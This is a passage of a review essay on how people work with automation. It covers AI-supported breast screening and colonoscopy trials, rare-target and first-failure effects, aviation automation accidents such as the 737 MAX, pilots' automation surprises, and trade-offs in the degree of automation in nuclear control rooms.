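The Swedish MASAI trial compared two ways of organising breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that two radiologists read examinations scoring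 10 and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, Lund University notes.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, summarises results in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

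Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that women benefit, because some of those cancers might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore compared rates of interval cancer in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did achieve its aim, which was to show that AI was not worse by more than a preset margin.

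Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at about 80.5 per cent against 73.8 per cent. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without it. Screening with AI thus found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. According to the position paper, most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early was probably useful. But even if every extra cancer had been harmless, sensitivity would have risen to 78 per cent, with 6.4 cancers per 1,000 found and 1.8 still missed. The interval cancers are therefore better evidence of benefit than the rise in sensitivity.

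Germany's PRAIM study, published in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, examined AI in a routine national programme. AI raised the detection rate by 18 per cent and the share of recalled women who had cancer by 20 per cent, so the recall rate must have stayed about the same (1.18 / 1.20 = 0.98). Radiologists chose when to use the AI, as pilots do with autopilots, so the cases read with it may have differed from those read without it. Still, the gain was in the same direction as MASAI's.

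The software itself sometimes needs adjusting before it can be used on new images. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from the British health service. The system found 54.1 per cent of the cancers and the first human reader found 43.7 per cent, though the system's specificity was slightly lower. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, the images differed enough from the old ones that they had to recalibrate its threshold. A clinic that skipped this step could, much as in Alberdi's experiment, give its radiologists an aid with a different error rate from the one they had learned to expect.

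### An example with 10,000 screens

Dratsch's radiologists were badly misled, yet the MASAI and PRAIM programmes found more cancers. Both results can be true of the same radiologists.

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have cancer. That share is realistic, since the rate ranged from 0.71 to 1.22 per cent in the studies with follow-up that *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed. Suppose also that, without AI, the programme finds 60 of the cancers and misses 20. In the study that compared software versions, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers found at screening and 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. At those rates, it would flag 52 of the 60 cancers that radiologists would find without it and 9 of the 20 that they would miss. Suppose that it also flags 900 healthy women.

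If the radiologists rely heavily on the software, they recall 6 of the 9 flagged cancers they would otherwise have missed, but they miss half of the unflagged cancers they would have found on their own. They also recall more of the healthy women whose images are flagged and fewer of those whose images are not.

| Women | Number | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 61 | 52 | 58 |
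| Cancer, not flagged | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Healthy, flagged | 900 | 60 | 90 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 9,020 | 90 | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 210 | 212 |

When the software misses a cancer, the radiologists' detection rate falls from 42 to 21 per cent, almost exactly the drop that Alberdi and colleagues found. The radiologists also wrongly recall 50 per cent more of the healthy women whom the software flags. Yet the screening programme finds 62 cancers instead of 60, and its specificity is still 98.5 per cent, because the extra false recalls among flagged women are balanced by fewer among unflagged women.

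The software helps the programme because it flags 61 cancers and misses only 19. But in a test set like Alberdi's, where it misses 20 of 30 cancers, the same radiologists would find about 14 with the software and 17 without it.

The bias still does harm. Without it the programme would have found 66 cancers, so four women miss out on an early diagnosis, and nobody could learn this from the programme's totals. (The example covers only cancers that would come to light within about two years, so it cannot reproduce MASAI's 29 per cent rise in detection.)

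Even the fall from eight to four may not be due to bias. In MASAI, only one radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, so a cancer among them could be missed because there was no second reader, even if the first ignored the software. A programme could separate the two causes by hiding the software's output for a random sample of these examinations while keeping the number of readers the same.

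Another way of using AI avoids most of the problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Examinations above a certain AI score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The AI could not make the radiologists search less carefully, though it could still sway the discussion. However, this arrangement still requires a second reading, and avoiding that was one of MASAI's main benefits.

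### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes small growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can develop into cancer. Detection software draws a box around a suspected polyp on the live video. Researchers usually measure success by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

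Many randomised trials have found that the software raises this rate, particularly by revealing very small polyps, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. It is unclear whether finding such small polyps saves lives. The same review cites a 39 per cent increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps. Removing them brings costs and anxiety without preventing cancer.

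Results from everyday practice are weaker. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies by Patel and colleagues and an international trial by Maas and colleagues. Neither found an effect among experienced doctors in ordinary settings. Since Maas's trial was randomised, a lack of randomisation cannot fully explain the difference. Doctors may also look harder while they are testing the software, and some may later find it annoying. Several doctors in Pedersen's study disliked the software's sound signal.

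In Pedersen and colleagues' data, the software's benefit seemed to depend on the doctor's experience. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. With the software, this share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent for seven less experienced doctors and went from 28.3 to 26.7 per cent for six experienced ones, a drop that could easily be due to chance. A hospital may therefore learn little from a trial's average gain unless its doctors resemble those in the trial.

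### Unaided detection after exposure to AI

If doctors get used to the boxes, they might become worse at finding polyps without them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) investigated this at Polish centres that had introduced detection software. They looked only at colonoscopies without the software and compared those from before its introduction with those from afterwards, when the doctors were using it for other patients. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports. (The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives 22.1 per cent, from an earlier version of the results.)

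This evidence comes from real patients in the field, but the study compared results before and after the software was introduced, without a control group. Anything else that changed at the centres between the two periods could have contributed, such as the workload, the time doctors spent on each examination or the mix of patients. In Pedersen's Norwegian data, doctors found larger polyps in 56 per cent of people under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30 per cent of those who came because of symptoms. If a fifth of a clinic's patients shifted from the first group to the second, its detection rate would fall by about five percentage points even if its doctors performed just as well. Researchers can adjust for such shifts statistically only if they have recorded them. A comparison with centres that never introduced the software would have provided a better check.

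Pedersen and colleagues followed their 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. After the removal, the less experienced doctors found larger polyps in 36.3 per cent of examinations and the experienced ones in 27.2 per cent. Neither figure differed significantly from the period before the software, so the researchers reported no loss or gain of skill.

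The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in Poland corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval. The less experienced doctors were still learning. Their last-phase colonoscopies took place on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss caused by the software. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study included only polyps of at least 5 mm, so a decline in finding smaller ones could have gone unnoticed.

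The two studies may also both be right, since they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the box might keep looking that way with the next patient, even if the software is off, and then return to the old habit after a few weeks without it.

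If so, "deskilling" is a misleading name for what happened in Poland, because the doctors still knew how to recognise a polyp but had changed how they looked at the screen. A hospital whose software breaks down for a day would still have a problem, since its doctors would have no time to readjust.

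## Noticing and handling rare failures

Detection software in a hospital may fail once in several years, and an autopilot may fail in a particular way only once in a pilot's career. Laboratory researchers make two claims about such rare problems. One, the first-failure effect, is that people respond worse to the first automation failure they encounter than to later ones. The other, the prevalence effect, is that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, with or without automation.

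If both effects hold at work, the usual complacency experiment overestimates, in one respect, how well people deal with automation failures, because its frequent failures give participants practice that a pilot never gets.

### One failure per person

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People who also had other tasks were less likely to notice the failure in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. They may have come to trust the automation, or they may just have been getting tired.

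Merlo and colleagues (2000) found that people often missed the first failure and did better on later ones. People learn from a first failure both that the aid can fail and what a failure looks like, but they can learn only the former from a warning before the session. Skitka's students knew from the start that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so a warning is probably a poor substitute for seeing a failure.

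If each person sees only one failure, an experimenter needs about 40 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a drop in the detection rate from 80 to 50 per cent. It is easy to recruit that many students but hard to recruit that many professionals. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts. The controllers did better with the aid than without it when it worked. They tended to do worse with it when it failed, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14). The failure condition also always came last, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

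Testing the first-failure effect in real operations requires knowing which failures each person has already encountered, and incident files seldom record this. Rare targets are easier to study because people who screen images make thousands of similar decisions, and researchers can insert cases with known answers.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in a simulated baggage screening task. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16 per cent when one display in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

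Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. Someone who has answered "no" dozens of times in a row may press the same key again even as they notice the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let people correct their previous answer, and the prevalence effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with more realistic images of baggage, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Slips explain the effect in some easy tasks, but probably not in tasks like airport screening.

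In further experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity changed people's decision threshold, not their ability to tell targets from other objects. When targets were rare, people missed them more often but also raised fewer false alarms. Several attempts to improve the threshold failed, but short periods of retraining worked. During retraining, targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. They then kept the better threshold for a while when targets became rare again.

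### Known cancers in a working clinic

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the prevalence effect in an urban hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half of the women had cancer.

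The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the later session. This 18-point difference is in the same direction as the laboratory result and fairly close in size. In the 2005 experiment, misses rose by 23 points when targets went from half of the displays to one in a hundred. Few of the effects examined so far have matched the laboratory this closely. But the study included only 50 cancers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the clinical miss rate alone runs from about 18 to 45 per cent.

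The two readings differed in more than prevalence. A radiologist in the clinic has interruptions and a queue of patients, and recalling a healthy woman frightens her and costs money. In the later session, a false alarm had neither effect, so the radiologists might have been more willing to report cancer even if only one case in a hundred had been positive. To isolate prevalence, the researchers would have needed a second session outside the clinic in which cancers were rare. A session with 50 cancers at a rate of one in 200 would require 10,000 cases, which explains why such studies are scarce.

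Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) kept the setting constant and varied only how common abnormalities were. In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, 14 readers examined chest images in which the share with a given abnormality ranged from 2 to 28 per cent. Prevalence had no significant effect on their overall accuracy, which seems to contradict both Wolfe's experiments and the hospital study.

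### A changed threshold or a changed ability

The studies mostly measured different things. Wolfe and Evans counted misses, which depend on a person's threshold for saying "yes". Gur and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. This measure does not change if a reader becomes stricter by the same amount on every image.

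Suppose a baggage screener inspects 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a weapon. The table uses the same bell-curve model as the mammogram examples, with an ability (*d′*) of 2.5 in both rows.

| Screener's threshold | Weapons found | Weapons missed | Harmless bags searched | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93 | 7 | about 1,510 | 0.96 |
| High | 70 | 30 | about 240 | 0.96 |

The screener misses over four times as many weapons with the high threshold, yet a study like Gur's would find no change. Gur and colleagues (2007) later found that readers' confidence ratings did shift with prevalence, which supports this reading. The range of prevalence may also matter, since the highest prevalence in Gur's earlier study was 28 per cent, well short of the 50 per cent that Wolfe and Evans used for comparison.

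Suppose the radiologists in the hospital study recalled 10 per cent of the healthy women in the clinic. If only their threshold changed in the later session, as the threshold account holds, false recalls should have risen to about 26 per cent when misses fell from 30 to 12 per cent. A much smaller rise would mean that they also discriminated better, for instance because they searched for longer. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people give up searching sooner when targets are rare. Someone who stops before reaching the target has lost some ability to detect it, and lowering the threshold would not restore that ability.

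A higher threshold for searching is often sensible. The screener in the table misses 23 more weapons but avoids about 1,270 unnecessary searches, or about 55 for each additional weapon missed. Most people would say that a missed weapon does more harm than 55 searches, and if so, the higher threshold is a mistake. It is probably reasonable for less harmful items, such as a forbidden bottle of shampoo.

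The same reasoning applies to a pilot who sees an odd instrument reading. Most odd readings are harmless, and a pilot who treated each one as a failure would have little time for anything else. Training pilots to recognise failures would not help much if they already see the odd reading but dismiss it.

### Fictional weapons in real baggage

Airport security can inject failures during real work through a method called threat image projection. Software adds a fictional gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, or shows a complete image of a bag that does not exist. Screeners do not know which images are real. A message tells those who report the fictional threat that it was a test, and tells those who clear the bag that they missed it.

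This avoids the long wait for natural failures. Real bombs are too rare to provide a useful estimate of a screener's miss rate, even over a lifetime. Suppose a screener inspects 1,000 bags a day and the software adds a threat to one in 50. After 20 working days, the airport has 400 results. If the screener has missed 20 per cent of the threats, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

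Projection also changes the conditions it measures. A screener who is shown 20 threats a day is not searching for something rare, even if none of the threats is real. If the prevalence effect holds, the measured detection rate will be higher than it would be without the software. This helps the airport, because frequent threats with immediate feedback resemble the retraining that helped Wolfe's participants. But it seriously limits what researchers can learn about how people detect something they have not seen for years.

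The results also apply only to threats like those in the software's library. Screeners may learn to recognise the library's images, or small flaws in how the software inserts them. A new kind of bomb would then be harder to find than the test results suggest, and its first appearance would be more like a first automation failure.

An airport could use the same software to test the prevalence effect directly. It could randomly assign lanes to receive a fictional threat in one bag in 50 or one in 500, then compare the share that screeners miss. All lanes would need the same mix of threats, and the test would need to run for months because the second group would see fictional threats a tenth as often. The airport should also record how many harmless bags each group flags for a search. Otherwise, it could not tell whether screeners missed more threats because they needed stronger evidence to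 flag a bag or because they inspected bags less well.

Cockpits have no safe equivalent, because a crew that sees a fictional engine failure may shut down a working engine. In baggage screening, the bag can wait on the belt for a few seconds while the screener reads a message.

### Three accidents and incidents with working automation

The failures in automation experiments may not resemble those in real operations. Experimenters usually make an aid stop, miss an event or give a wrong answer, with no cause that the participant could discover. Such experiments leave out failures like the three aviation events in Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, in which a fault elsewhere led the automation to do something harmful.

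| Case | Initial fault | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas flight 72 (2008) | A unit that measures the aircraft's motion and airflow sent some data with the wrong label | The flight control computers pushed the nose down |
| Turkish Airlines flight 1951 (2009) | A radio altimeter wrongly indicated that the aircraft was at ground level | The automatic throttle cut the power for landing |
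| Boeing 737 MAX crashes (2018 and 2019) | A sensor greatly overstated the angle between the wing and the oncoming air | A system called MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down |

On the Turkish flight, the autopilot used the other altimeter, which worked. It kept following the normal path to the runway at Amsterdam, raising the nose as the aircraft slowed, until the wings lost lift. Nine people died. The autopilot and the automatic throttle both worked as designed, given the data they received. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board, Dekker (2009) called the crash an automation surprise.

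The Qantas case is closer to an ordinary malfunction. The false data came in brief bursts, and the checks that should have rejected them let some through. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) see it as a basic fault combined with a weakness in the software's design. The aircraft pitched down without warning and injured more than 100 people, but the crew landed it.

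MCAS was meant to push the nose down if the aircraft came close to a stall. In its original form, it activated only when the sensor gave a high reading, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for about nine seconds, and could do so repeatedly. The designers expected pilots to treat a fault in MCAS like any other runaway trim, for which they had a checklist.

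But the same sensor fed other systems. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the bad reading also set off a stall warning on the captain's side, lowered his displayed altitude by more than 200 feet and his displayed speed by 13 knots, and produced a warning about the feel of the controls. The pilots were already dealing with several apparent problems when MCAS began to act. They also could not see the sensor's reading. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that someone who had seen it would have noticed that the aircraft was supposedly stalling while accelerating and climbing normally, and would have suspected the sensor.

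The two crashes, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, killed 346 people. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the trim motor and reached their destination. Both Lion Air crews were facing this failure for the first time, so the first-failure effect cannot explain why only one survived. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, pilots had received instructions about the problem, which helped the Ethiopian crew to identify it. They also cut the power to the trim motor, but at high speed they could not turn the trim wheel by hand, and they later switched the power back on.

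In a typical experiment, people do little diagnosis because pressing one button corrects the fault. Such an experiment can measure how well they notice a failure, but it provides almost no evidence about how they work out what is wrong when several alarms are active at once.

In most experiments, the aid also fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. An experienced operator may know that a system becomes unreliable in icing conditions or after a certain kind of maintenance, and watch it more closely then. Random failures could therefore make people look worse than they are at work. But the operator's experience would not help with a sensor fault that nobody had foreseen.

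### Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy

Skraaning and Jamieson propose three categories of trouble that automation causes for people, and a fourth that they keep separate:

- Elementary automation failures are isolated faults in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- Systemic automation failures arise from the interplay between automation and the sensors, equipment or other functions around it.
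- Human-automation interaction breakdowns happen when the design does not suit the people who use it, for example because the system has hidden modes of operation.
- Human and organisational slips and misconceptions include switching a system off by accident or misunderstanding it after poor training.

Skraaning and Jamieson believe that experimenters have studied the first category almost exclusively. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) placed 93 studies of automated driving in the taxonomy and found that 82 involved interaction breakdowns, mostly situations in which the car entered an unexpected mode. Only two involved systemic failures. Driving research therefore also lacks variety and neglects systemic failures, but its standard failure is not an aid that simply stops.

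The taxonomy's categories overlap. Misleading advice could be an elementary failure, if it came from a programming error, or an interaction breakdown. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, makes a similar point about training. Operators may fail to understand a system because their course was poor, or because the interface is too obscure for any reasonable course to explain. She suggests using the categories as labels, several of which can apply to the same event. This seems right for describing accidents, but it is less convenient for an experimenter comparing two kinds of failure, because the comparison works only if each failure clearly belongs to one kind.

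Cooke accepts the category of systemic failures but objects to treating human slips as a separate category. A pilot's misunderstanding of MCAS came partly from Boeing's decision not to draw attention to the new system, so the mistake was a product of how the automation was designed and introduced.

Van Paassen and colleagues offer another scheme, which divides failures into basic, design-induced, coordination and systemic ones. Their example of a design-induced failure is from the January 2024 flight on which a panel blew out of a 737 MAX. The cockpit door was designed to open automatically if the cabin lost pressure. When it opened, it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Everything had worked as intended, but the designers had not thought through this situation.

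A more basic objection is that operators respond to the situation, whatever type of failure caused it. If an aircraft starts to descend when it should not, the crew first has to stop the descent, usually by switching off the automation and flying by hand. Mechanics can find out later whether the software or a sensor was at fault. On this view, a taxonomy of causes is useful to engineers but cannot predict what a crew will do.

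The 737 MAX shows where this objection goes too far. Switching off the autopilot is the usual first response to trouble with automation, but it was one of the conditions that allowed MCAS to act. In the last seconds of the Turkish flight, the stall warning sounded and the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the automatic throttle was still engaged and pulled them back. In both cases, the usual response didn't work because of the kind of failure the crew was dealing with.

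An experiment that Cooke describes also suggests that people's response to a failure can depend on its apparent source. Demir and colleagues (2021) had teams of three take reconnaissance photographs with a simulated drone. An actor played one team member, whom the other two believed to be an artificial agent. When a display failed, the two real participants passed each other the missing information. When the supposed agent failed to understand them, they could make progress only by repeating the request, and they often gave up and moved to the next target. Some thought the fault must be their own, because the machine ought to know the task better than beginners did. But the participants also had different options for dealing with the two failures, so their beliefs about the machine may not fully explain the difference in their responses.

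*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should mainly work out how the interface can show the crew what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed. The Turkish crash supports this argument, since a pilot who knows that the throttle has entered its landing mode at nearly 2,000 feet can disconnect it without knowing why it did so. However, the display did show the mode, and displaying information does not guarantee that anyone will notice or understand it.

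In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) looked at crews' responses in 20 incident reports and five accident reports, including those on Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX crashes. They found that pilots have trouble deciding when to stop investigating a malfunction and start planning to land somewhere else. Experienced crews made well-timed decisions, while time pressure seemed to make responses worse. The FAA chose the five accidents as relevant examples, and Chandra and colleagues call their observations somewhat speculative. Still, deciding when to stop investigating is an important part of handling a failure, and an experiment in which pressing a button ends each failure cannot measure it.

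### What airline pilots report

Accidents are the worst outcomes of failures, so they are a poor guide to ordinary failures. A survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots provides a broader sample. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year, which rarely have serious consequences. They asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Landman (2017) distinguishes this kind of surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. A slow change of speed can surprise a pilot without startling them.

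*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports that the pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours and made a median of 28 flights a month. Three surprises a year would be roughly one in every 110 flights. In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. The estimate relies on volunteers' memories, and pilots with a memorable surprise may have been more likely to respond. But even if the true rate were a third as high, airline pilots would encounter odd behaviour from automation far more often than the figure of one failure in 10 million hours implies.

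A participant in an experiment usually meets the same failure again, so the first one is good preparation for the second. A pilot may have been surprised by automation 50 times without ever seeing an automatic throttle cut the power in mid-approach. The pilot knows that automation can fail, but each new kind of failure is still a first failure. Whether the first-failure effect carries over from the laboratory therefore depends on whether it matters more to have learned that the aid can fail or to have learned what the particular failure looks like.

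De Boer and Dekker used the survey to compare two models, from which they derived three contrasting predictions. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, people trust the automation too much and pay too little attention to it. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's model of sensemaking, pilots fit what they see into their current understanding of the situation until the mismatch becomes too great, and then they revise that understanding.

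| Question | Parasuraman and Manzey's model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce trust? | Yes, often considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change and 9% a large reduction |
| Who or what revealed the problem? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% had an alert, 5% heard from the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% named a system malfunction |

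De Boer and Dekker conclude that all three results favour the sensemaking model. The first is the most convincing, because if a single bad experience usually destroyed trust, more than 9 per cent of the pilots should have reported a large reduction. However, Parasuraman and Manzey wrote only that one such experience may reduce trust considerably, and pilots who were surprised by the result of their own typing mistake have no reason to trust the computer less.

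The second result is weaker because people can report only the surprises they noticed, so mode changes that passed unnoticed and did no harm are missing from the answers. The survey's statistical tests do not help, since they show only that the answers were not spread evenly over the options, and neither model predicted an even spread.

The survey's findings on causes are the most doubtful. Pilots most often blamed a system malfunction, which neither model predicts. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret this answer as a lack of understanding, arguing that aircraft systems are too reliable for real malfunctions to be likely. They may be right about many cases, but they assume much of what the survey was supposed to test. Malfunctions posed a threat on about 20 per cent of the ordinary flights in the observations that the FAA's working group used, so some of the pilots were probably right.

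The percentages are also hard to compare because they are not all shares of the same total. Pilots could name several causes for each surprise, and they gave 315 causes for 180 surprises. The 63 per cent for malfunctions is a share of the surprises, but the 12 per cent for too much trust is 38 of the 315 causes. As a share of the surprises, it would be 21 per cent. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is a share of the surprises, like the figure for malfunctions, then pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, and the result no longer favours the sensemaking model. When asked separately about surprises in general, pilots rated lack of knowledge only a little higher than too much trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

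*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* provides better evidence that pilots lack knowledge, because it tested them. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19 to 86 per cent across the cases, and it fell as the automation became more complex. Pilots with more flying experience did no better. They may still handle such events better, as Chandra and colleagues' accident reports suggest, because a pilot can keep an aircraft under control without being able to explain what the automation did.

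## Degree of automation and nuclear control rooms

Airline pilots had more trouble explaining surprising behaviour when the automation behind it was more complex, so automating less might make failures easier to handle. Many human factors researchers argue that the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Wickens and his co-workers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

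The degree of automation depends on which stage of a task the machine performs and how much of that stage it performs. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying out an action. Software that highlights a stuck valve has a low degree of automation, while software that closes the valve by itself has a high one. A power company replacing its paper procedures has to choose between such systems. If the lumberjack effect holds in control rooms, the company should not choose a system simply because it automates the most.

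### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for the effect in 18 experiments. They included only experiments that compared degrees of automation on a task and measured performance while the automation worked. Each experiment also had to measure either performance after the automation unexpectedly failed or situation awareness before the failure. Some also provided workload data.

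More automation was associated with better routine performance and, more weakly, with lower workload. It was also associated with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after failures. All four results were in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts.

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) explains how the meta-analysis combined such different experiments. For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation, ranked the results by statistical significance, and correlated the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly worse with the highest than with either of the others, which do not differ significantly. Performance is worse with more automation in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is a tie, so tau is −2/√(3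 × 2), or −0.82.

This method can show whether an outcome rises or falls with automation, but not by how much. A delay of one second counts as much as a delay of one minute if both are statistically significant. Every non-significant difference counts as a tie, so a small experiment often produces a tau of zero even if the true effect is large.

Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. Calhoun and colleagues tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and Cummings and Mitchell tested military personnel on a task for a future system that only partly matched their expertise. Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots in a full-scope simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the results of these four and added their own experiment with nuclear operators. The table below gives the values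 of tau for the main task, with a dash where they list none.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after failure | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 1 | – | – | – |
| Jamieson and Skraaning | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

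Jamieson and Skraaning correctly conclude that there is little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work, but the table contains just as little evidence against it. Only one of the experiments, with 20 participants, has a value for performance after a failure. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition. Cummings and Mitchell's participants did worse with high automation (p = 0.07), but the meta-analysis had to count this result as a tie.

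### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported the experiment with nuclear operators in full. Eight crews of three licensed operators followed operating procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, either by hand or with software at one of three higher degrees of automation. The researchers who collected the data in 2002 had not planned to test the lumberjack effect.

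Each crew began by testing the plant's pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue because the plant was not in the state that the next step required. The operators were supposed to isolate the stuck valve by closing another one, called a block valve. The plant then had a disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, in which the relief system helped to keep it safe. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the relief system opened once more. During both the disturbance and the shutdown, the crew again had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. Every crew went through four versions of this scenario, one with each degree of automation.

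The degree of automation had no significant effect on how fast or how well the crews dealt with the fault, or on their workload. Situation awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. But the operators reported worse cooperation with the automation and more difficulty from being out of the loop, meaning no longer closely involved in controlling the plant.

In a 2018 talk, they gave the test statistics for the last three results. These are enough to calculate partial eta squared, which here is the share of variation that the degree of automation accounts for after stable differences between operators are removed. For the *F* values in this experiment, it equals 3*F*/(3*F* + 63).

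| Measure | Change with more automation | *F* | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Difficulty from being out of the loop | Worse | 5.12 | 0.20 |

Jamieson and Skraaning's talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, gives 0.30 for situation awareness instead of 0.11. The higher figure comes from a test for a steady rise across the four degrees of automation, which gave a p value of 0.01. Such a test is reasonable because the lumberjack effect predicts a steady fall. But 0.30 is not comparable with the figures for the two ratings, which come from a test for any difference between the four degrees. By that test, the situation awareness result has a p value just above 0.05 and is the weakest of the three.

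The 63 in the formula also implies that the analysis used answers from 22 individual operators. Operators in the same crew had experienced the same events and talked to each other, so the 22 answers from eight crews contain less information than 22 independent answers would.

### A fault in the plant or in the software

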